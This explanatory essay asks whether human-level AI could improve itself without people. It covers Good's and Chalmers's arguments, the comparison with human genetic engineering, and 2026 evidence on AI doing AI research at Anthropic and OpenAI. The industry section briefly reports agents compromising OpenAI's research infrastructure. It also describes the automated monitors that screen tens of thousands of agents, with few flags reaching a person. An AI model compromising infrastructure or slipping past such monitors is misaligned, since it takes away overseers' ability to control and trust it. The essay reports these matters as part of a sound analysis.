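# Could human-level AI improve its own hardware and software without people, and is human genetic engineering a good comparison?

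## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself without people?

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. People who study AI disagree about whether this process would proceed by itself once AI reached human level. Some argue that it inevitably would, because making AI is intellectual work, so a machine that can do intellectual work can make AI, including a better version of itself. Others argue that each step would still need human labour, money and permission.

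Both sides then cite humans as evidence. People have always had human-level intelligence but haven't redesigned their own brains, which seems to count against the claim that self-improvement is inevitable. But perhaps they only lacked the equipment, and they now have CRISPR, a family of tools that cut or rewrite DNA at a chosen place.

### How good is "human-level"?

Human-level AI is an AI system that does intellectual work about as well as a capable person across most fields. Other writers use a slightly lower standard. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), requires only that the system be at least as intelligent as an average human. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

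The median person can't train a neural network or lay out a computer chip, so a machine that only matched the median person would be a poor AI researcher. Anyone who argues that a "human-level" AI could improve itself therefore has to mean one closer to a competent engineer, at least in the fields that AI research draws on.

Real systems are unlikely to match a person evenly across tasks. Current models already beat people at many tasks but lack breadth, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI at median human level to already be superhuman in many respects. The human level also rises as better tools and textbooks make people more capable. Software can be copied perfectly, including its memories, so anyone with one human-level program and enough computers has a workforce. Chalmers raises a more basic worry, that the whole discussion assumes intelligence is a single thing that can be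 compared by amount. He adopts the assumption to keep the argument simple and admits that someone might reject it. "Human-level" is best read as a rough range, and people may never agree on when AI reached it.

### What there is to improve

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples or scores. Training a model and each later use of it require compute, the amount of calculation available to train, test or run AI. Ordinary programs, called the scaffolding or harness, feed the model instructions and connect it to tools.

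Someone who wants a better AI can therefore work on several different things. Roughly from the easiest to change to the hardest:

1. The instructions and tools around the model. A shop adds a line to its chatbot's standing instructions, telling it to check the stock list before it promises a delivery date. The answers improve the same day.
2. The weights. A hospital takes an existing speech-recognition model and trains it further on recordings of its own doctors, and the model stops mishearing the names of drugs.
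3. The training methods and data. The makers of a translation app throw the badly translated pages out of their collection and train the next version from scratch on the rest.
4. The chip designs. A phone maker's engineers rearrange the circuits of a processor so that next year's handset can translate speech without draining the battery.
5. The chip factories. A manufacturer puts up a new plant with machines that print finer circuits, and it needs the building, the machines and a trained staff before it sells a single chip.

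The instructions, weights, methods and data count as software, and the chips and factories as hardware. The order isn't strict. For instance, changing a training method can mean editing a few lines of code, but finding out whether the edit helped takes enough compute to train a model with it.

Many of the systems that researchers describe as recursively self-improving work only at the top of that list. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that, among software agents, the term now covers loops that improve prompts, tools or memory without changing the model. This approach is attractive because, as the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out, an agent can inspect and edit its own harness. That makes editing the harness the most concrete form of self-rewriting.

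STOP, an early program that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, gives some idea of how far such editing can go. As *Dalek* (2026) describes it, a language model runs an "improver" that rewrites programs to raise their score on some measure, and the improver then receives its own code to rewrite. The model's weights never change. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so the direction of change depended on the quality of the frozen model.

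*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states the general proposition that repeated self-modification runs into diminishing returns if the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed and quality has an upper bound. The system escapes them only if that set keeps growing by enough. Frozen weights plausibly impose an eventual ceiling, and exceeding it would require changes to the weights or the network's design, as well as better ways to test the results. But new tools can expand what a system can reach without changing its weights, so the paper notes that frozen weights alone don't prove that progress is about to level off.

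### Who or what is the "self"?

In the kind of self-improvement that matters for the larger dispute, a development process usually builds a successor to its existing models, and those models do part of the work. The development process here means a company with its staff, existing models, code, data and computers. The old model doesn't get any smarter, but it helps produce a new one that then takes its place in the process. STOP comes closer to what the phrase "self-improvement" suggests, which is a program that edits its own code.

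Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as AI facilitating its own research and development, with the "self" understood as purely structural. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which sets out a mathematical model of the loop, also takes the whole research-and-development system as its unit. It treats how fully the loop closes as a property of the process, not just of how independently the AI works. This seems right, because even a very independent AI is part of a slow loop if each of its proposals waits a month for a committee. The model also includes a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that results.

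AI can also improve without changes to its code. Genewein and colleagues describe how an AI could use a great deal of compute to work on hard problems, and its developers could then train the next model on the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in roughly this way, while its basic design stayed fixed. Another route they describe is division of labour, where groups of specialised AIs work more efficiently and use the resources this frees up to specialise further, though they say it is unclear whether this will matter much for AI.

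People can be involved in AI development to very different degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's own history into stages. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots, and later let AI agents edit whole files. By 2026, they were handing over hours of work to agents that run code and delegate to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic dates only "20XX?", agents build and train models themselves.

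Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last stage, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says this stage has not arrived and is not inevitable. Others use the term more broadly, so people who agree on the facts about current AI can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops involving people are arguably already running, such as automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), following a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes weak self-improvement, where performance rises within a fixed framework, from strong self-improvement, where the system's capacity to improve itself also gets better. It finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached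 the strong kind.

### Work, money and consent

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that each new version of Claude, the company's AI model, could one day come from the previous version "without human involvement" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). That phrase can mean at least three things that don't depend on one another.

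Self-improvement without people can mean that nobody writes the code, chooses the experiments or checks the results, and, if the claim extends to hardware, that nobody installs the machines. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because "better" always means better by some test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* includes such a test in its definition of self-improvement, and it distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed outside test from systems that also change the test. If people wrote the test, the improvement still depends on some human work, even if they did it all in advance.

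It can mean that an AI improves itself without human money. Somebody has to pay for the chips, electricity and buildings, even if an AI does all the research for free. This would still be true in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, where AI does the research and Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on how much compute there is and how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. To do without human money, an AI would have to earn its own or take the resources it needs.

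Improvement without people can also mean improvement without human consent. This could mean only that nobody is asked to approve a particular step or, more strongly, that nobody could stop the process even if they tried. Chalmers allows for refusal in his argument for an intelligence explosion. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters. He concedes that a lack of resources is hard to classify, since one can describe it either as an obstacle to using an ability or as a sign that the ability never existed.

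In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week, while the agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours of work.

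Within the task, the agents needed almost no human work, though people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents needed Anthropic to supply about $18,000 of compute and to consent to the project, which it could have decided not to run. The 97% is therefore evidence about the need for human work in one kind of task, not about the need for money or consent.

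Conversely, an AI that earned enough from customers to rent computers would need no investor, but it might still depend on technicians to replace broken machines.

### Where the claim of inevitability comes from

The classic version of the claim comes from the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", meaning that AI capabilities would rise very fast and at an increasing rate, leaving human intelligence far behind.

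Most writers date Good's passage to 1965, though some copies carry a later year. Good finished his first draft in April 1963, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to a text Good wrote in 1959.

Later writers have disputed Good's word "unquestionably", but even if it is justified, his claim applies only to a machine that already far surpasses every human in intelligence. He did not say that a machine merely equal to a person would set off the explosion, so Chalmers treats the step from human-level AI to AI beyond the cleverest human as a separate premise.

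Good also attached a condition that people tend to leave out. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and Chalmers, like many others, ends the quotation there. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes the rest of the sentence, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was sure that an intelligence explosion would happen, but he had to assume that people could control it.

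### Why human beings come into it

Humans are the only known example of human-level intelligence, so they are the only case we can study to see what a mind at that level has done to improve itself. The modern form of the comparison is based on genetics. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries instructions for something a cell makes, usually a protein. A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, with a copy in nearly every cell. Somatic editing changes DNA in a living person's body cells, and the change is not inherited. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change passes to descendants.

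The genome is the nearest thing a person has to source code. Genewein and colleagues compare human genetic code to an AI's code and the description of its hardware, but note that AIs have fine-grained and rapid access to theirs, while humans don't. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers also distinguishes people from machines, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires a method of making minds that can itself be extended repeatedly, and that biological reproduction can't be.

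The philosopher David Pearce uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he predicts that people, whom he calls "recursively self-improving organic robots", will reach superintelligence by editing their own genetic source code. If he is right, human beings are another case of recursive self-improvement, and their record so far is not evidence against it.

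## Does human-level intelligence bring the power to improve itself?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up two sentences. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
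4. Those machines can design better machines still, and so on.

The last step needs another premise, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers adds that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If that machine can design a better machine than any that people can design, it can therefore design one better than itself.

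For a machine that is only human-level, the same reasoning shows only that it can design a machine as good as itself, because people designed it and it designs machines as well as they do. Hall (2007) draws the same distinction in *Self-improving AI*. Being able to build an equal doesn't imply that either people or the machine can keep improving without limit.

Human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the ability to do a job at human level included the ability to improve whatever does the job. In ordinary life, it usually doesn't. A court interpreter can translate Polish into English all day without knowing how to alter a brain to make it interpret faster.

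Human researchers have made AI better year after year, so a machine as good as a competent AI researcher could help to improve AI too. But one such machine would give a laboratory the equivalent of one more researcher, which is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

Good did consider a machine with only human-level intelligence. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building one, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that the machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support that figure, so his argument for getting from human-level intelligence to an intelligence explosion depends on a guess about cost.

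### A method that can be extended

The step beyond human level is the second of three premises in Chalmers's argument. Without the qualifications about disasters and refusals, they are:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

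Chalmers defends the claim that human-level AI would soon lead to AI beyond human level, where "soon" means within decades. He starts with how people are likely to have built the human-level AI. He calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Writing a program by hand is extendible, because almost every program has room for improvement. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, is also extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Simulating a human brain isn't obviously extendible, because a more exact simulation only gets closer to the same brain. Neither is biological reproduction, though Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might one day change this.

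This is a decent argument that AI won't stop at human level. But Chalmers writes that "we will have the capacity to extend the method", where "we" means people. Phone makers improve on last year's phone without the phone's help, and AI developers could improve on human-level AI in the same way. So the premise can be true even if human-level AI can't improve itself.

In Chalmers's argument, the AI takes over as designer only once it is more intelligent than any human. Each machine then builds a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount. For this to continue, the argument relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the argument's most crucial assumption and accepts that it may fail. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%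 and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%, however many generations there were.

To support the thesis, he compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer where the average person would have designed "nothing of importance". The example is suggestive, but it covers only two people, and the thesis has to hold across a whole series of machines.

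The proportionality claim is also hard to test, because the answer depends on how one measures intelligence. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, notes that chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. This seems to count against proportionality if progress is measured in rating points, but each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so those odds grew exponentially too. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what "far more intelligent" means.

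### People as the counterexample

Billions of people have had human-level intelligence, and many have tried to make themselves or their children smarter, for example with stimulants or tutors. But no one, not even people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, has redesigned their own brain. Anyone who claims that human-level intelligence inevitably leads to self-improvement has to explain why it hasn't in humans, the only case we have.

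Hall adds that chimpanzees have chimpanzee-level intelligence but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. So having a certain level of intelligence doesn't guarantee the ability to make another mind of that level, let alone a better one.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued along these lines in *The New Yorker* in 2021. According to *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a reader's notes with the same title as the essay, the idea of an intelligence explosion would imply that a person with an IQ of 100 knows how to reach 120, a person at 120 knows how to go higher, and so on. People with an IQ of 100 plainly don't know how to do this. The ability may appear only at a much higher IQ, such as 300, but nobody has shown that even then it would lead to a series of improvements rather than just one.

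Some software can improve itself, but only for one round. A compiler translates the code people write into code a machine can run. If programmers write a compiler that produces faster code, they can compile its own source code with it and get a faster compiler. But when they run the faster compiler on the same source code, they get the same program back. To improve it again, somebody needs a new idea about compilers.

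Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens "not at the level of individuals but at the level of human civilization" (quoted in Brain Networks Laboratory's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?*, 2021). People today are no more intelligent than their ancestors, he says, but they have better cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, and they use these to invent more powerful tools. This seems right as history. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly accepts it, along with most of Chiang's other arguments, but he thinks one simple assumption undermines Chiang's whole essay.

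François Chollet, who created the neural-network toolkit Keras, had already made a more sweeping version of the case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 1990s that an intelligence explosion is possible, quotes much of it in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's main claim is that a brain is only one part of a larger system. He argues that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have achieved less because they would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and few intellectual challenges. If the brain set the limit, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and gain exceptional control over their surroundings, which he says they don't do.

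Chollet then applies this to AI, arguing that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person. If one is ever built, he says, civilisation will build it, meaning countless people working for a very long time with books, computers and mathematics. He argues that this AI could not then develop AI greater than itself, "no more than any of us can."

### How Yudkowsky answers Chollet

In the MIRI piece, Yudkowsky gives his stock reply to arguments like Chollet's, which is to ask why they don't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket, but people have walked on the Moon. He adds that people's minds differ far less than minds in general could. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. So the modest careers of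 very clever people are poor evidence about what a machine with advantages on that scale could do.

That is a good answer to the claim that superhuman intelligence would achieve little. It applies less to human-level AI, which by definition is no more intelligent than people, though it might be faster.

Yudkowsky's best example on civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go collectively, and no individual could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. A single system can therefore sometimes outdo what a civilisation has accumulated, and Chollet needs to explain why building AI is different.

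Self-improvement is harder in AI research than in Go, though the differences don't make it impossible. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play out and score a game with very little computation, whereas testing a new training method can take a long and expensive training run. AlphaGo Zero also got better at playing Go, not at designing Go programs, and DeepMind's engineers had worked out how it should learn.

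He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, probably because speech carries so little information between them. If so, a machine might match a large group without needing the group's total brainpower. The game also gives some reason for caution about large groups of AIs, because a thousand of them will outperform one by a wide margin only if they combine better than Kasparov's opponents did. They may well do so, since programs can exchange far more information than people can by speaking.

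### Access to the machinery

People may have failed to improve their brains because they lacked access to them, not because they lacked intelligence. A commenter on the economics site Econlib (2013) said that people with high IQs have no "high leverage way to modify the way their brains work", while a machine with access to its own source code does. An AI researcher can train a network with wider layers to see whether it learns better, but a neuroscientist can't get a human cortex with wider layers to test.

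However, an AI could have access to its own weights without understanding them. The file that holds them contains billions of numbers, with no indication of which to change. In that respect a neural network is more like a brain than an ordinary program, and people still disagree about how much easier it is to edit than a brain.

If the reply is right, it explains the human record without implying that human-level intelligence is enough for self-improvement. A being with that intelligence could improve itself only if it also had access to its own machinery, and even then it might not succeed.

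### A thousand copies

The human record also comes mostly from individuals working at human speed, and AI wouldn't have to work alone or at that speed. Software is easy to copy, so a laboratory with one human-level AI and enough computers has something closer to a research institute than to a single clever employee. Faster computers also make each copy run faster.

Hall considered the effect of speed alone. He expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster for the same money in the ten years after human-level AI arrived. The AI could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. The factor of 1,000 assumes that speed doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, computers would become 32 times faster over the decade, which is still far outside human experience.

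A bolder argument has the AIs design the faster computers themselves. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and no longer endorses. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' work, and that the designers are human-level AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years by the calendar. The designers are now twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. However many doublings there are, the total

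2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

never exceeds four years. The laws of physics would end the series at some point, as Chalmers says. A more immediate problem is that it counts only the designers' thinking time and leaves out the time it takes to make and test anything.

A small example shows how much this matters. Assume that:

- a company can afford to run 1,000 copies of an AI that is as good as one competent engineer;
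- each copy works ten times as fast as a person;
- the copies work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works 40.

Each copy then does the work of 42 engineers (10 × 168 ÷ 40), so the thousand copies do the work of 42,000. One engineer's failure to improve anything is weak evidence of what a workforce of that size could do.

But suppose a human team needs a year to produce a better training method, with nine months spent thinking and coding and three months waiting for test models to train. If AI copies that work 42 times faster replace the people one for one, the nine months shrink to about six and a half days, but the wait is still three months. The whole project now takes about 98 days, which makes it less than four times faster. The company could use its remaining copies on other projects, but those need their own test runs, and the copies themselves use compute that could have gone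 to testing.

Chollet, as MIRI quotes him, claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky answered with a similar thought experiment. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but they still used ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. In the simple model above, that is possible only if waiting makes up no more than about 2% of the original work. He expected the researchers to cut the waiting by choosing smaller, faster experiments, but nobody knows how small the experiments could get before they stopped being informative. Still, even a fourfold gain would show that Chollet's claim was too strong.

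In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He says physicists 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism to get the results of a biology experiment sooner. These limits matter less for AI software, because the experiments run on computers and can often be made smaller. They matter more for chips, because someone has to manufacture a chip before testing it.

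### The "bootstrap fallacy"

AI researchers tried to build self-improving programs long before today's neural networks, with discouraging results. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which helped found the field, listed self-improvement among its topics. Hall writes that over the next half-century, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a narrow area, while programs with a wider range gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but they seemed to work well at first and then stopped making progress. Many in the field concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, even in principle, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

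Hall thinks this conclusion goes too far. Those programs failed, but perhaps all of them were below some threshold of ability that a better program could cross. He finds hints of a threshold in prehistory. Neanderthals had brains about 10% bigger than ours, yet by his account their technology barely changed for 100,000 years, while modern humans kept inventing. He admits that knowledge of Neanderthals was changing quickly as he wrote, so the comparison is weak evidence.

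Hall puts more trust in an argument about science. An individual scientist forgets, gets set in their ways and dies. The scientific community has none of these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and connect them into something that works like a scientific community. So if civilisations improve themselves and individuals don't, that is a reason to consider communities of AIs rather than to conclude, as Chiang does, that AI can't improve itself.

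Hall suggests that the average human mind may fall just short of what open-ended improvement requires. He puts the IQ that a research scientist needs at about 140 and wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of ordinary work done, while one at 140 or 200 would take off. These numbers are shaky because, as Hall notes, IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He concludes more cautiously that self-improvement can't build on itself without limit until there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff will be slower than people might have imagined.

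One difficulty for the argument from copies is that identical copies may not disagree with each other. Hall values the scientific community partly because its members disagree, and he gives the example of Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. A thousand copies of one AI would probably share its blind spots, so if the original would have dismissed Wegener, the others probably would too. Developers could vary the copies' training or instructions, but they would have to do so in ways that produce real disagreement.

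AI has gained programming skills, on which self-improvement most depends, earlier than Hall predicted. He thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but companies now give AI agents hours of programming work at a time.

### The difficulty of the next step

Chiang, Chollet and human history do show that a mind can be at human level without knowing how to improve itself, so being human-level can't be the whole reason to expect that an AI will. But they haven't shown that human-level AI would be stuck where people are, because people can't copy themselves, speed up their own thinking or test changes to their own design in an afternoon.

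General intelligence may not be the right thing to measure. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, start the feedback loop from an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". Chalmers likewise shows that his argument works without general intelligence, as long as some ability helps its owner create systems with more of that same ability. He suggests programming as a candidate. An AI could have enough of such an ability and still be bad at running a restaurant.

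The speed of progress then depends on how hard the next improvement is and how much work AIs and people can put into it. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the amount of research that can be done in a given time. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If each takes three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even if the AIs are well past human level.

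## How much of the work on AI software does AI do now?

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, and agents were doing much of the routine experimental work there and at OpenAI. People at both companies still decided which problems to work on, which results to pursue and whether to release a model. Neither company claims that an AI has built its own successor.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which hold the records and decide what to count and publish. Outsiders have also tested AI agents on real research questions. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

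### One cycle of the work

Suppose that a laboratory's model makes mistakes with long legal contracts, and the laboratory wants the next version to do better.

Someone first has to decide that contracts are worth the effort, and people still make that decision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

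AI does help with smaller choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But these moments were selected because the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

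The next step is to write the code, such as a program that turns contracts into training exercises. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, while engineers direct the work and review the code. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so their reviews have become a bottleneck.

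The laboratory then trains small models with and without the new exercises. Agents are good at keeping such experiments running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two to three days. OpenAI had teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

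A new model might read contracts better than the last one but do arithmetic worse. AI agents can analyse results like these, but people at OpenAI judge which ones to pursue. Anthropic's staff are also still better than AI at deciding which results to trust and when an approach won't work.

If the idea survives, the laboratory uses it to train a full-sized model. OpenAI said in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI left this contribution out of the 81-page document describing the model.

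Finally, the laboratory tests the model and decides whether to release it. AI can grade many of the tests, but people at OpenAI decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the summer of 2026 they paused one kind of training on their latest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure.

People can supervise only a small part of this work directly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. One automated monitor checks their actions before they happen. Another checks the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

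### What the companies count

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be an undercount, because the company can't trace every line, and some lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools.

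Even a perfect count of AI-written code would be a poor measure of how much of the research AI does. A person who spends a morning working out what to test and then asks Claude for 500 lines of code has done much of the work without writing any of the code.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From that increase, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

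Anthropic runs a narrower test that is easier to interpret. Each time it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The results can still be compared with each other, because the models and the person had the same task.

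In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leads" refers to AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, according to Mint, but Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

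OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" seems fair, because over six months people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but an agent's day can include a lot of work that nobody uses.

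The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and they use AI for some of the grading. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude decides whether a coding session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an agent to classify its agents' successes.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had "significant issues" with an earlier Anthropic survey cited in the company's February risk report. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

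Developers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, METR estimated that AI reduced the time taken by returning developers by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The true gain could be much larger, because the later trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Both trials used much older tools than the companies had by late 2026, so they are better evidence about the reliability of surveys than about the current speed of research.

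### Two papers that failed

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project whose success had not been reduced to a score. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and people who had spent months working on the original papers graded the results.

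One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for renting processors.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. This surprised the research team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

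But the papers were bad. The graders gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

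The agents also received criticism from a separate agent, which reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons that the human graders later gave. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering the experiments, as they needed to. Kirgis and colleagues did not find them faking results, and the agents gave up their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them.

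Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way, so the fault probably wasn't specific to one model. Newer models may do better. Still, the original researchers' specific complaints are more informative than a conference acceptance would have been. An earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, had one of three papers pass review at a workshop, but reviewers at AI conferences disagree so often that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

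Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on this open-ended kind of research. Anthropic believes that ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still speed up most of the work.

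### Is progress getting faster?

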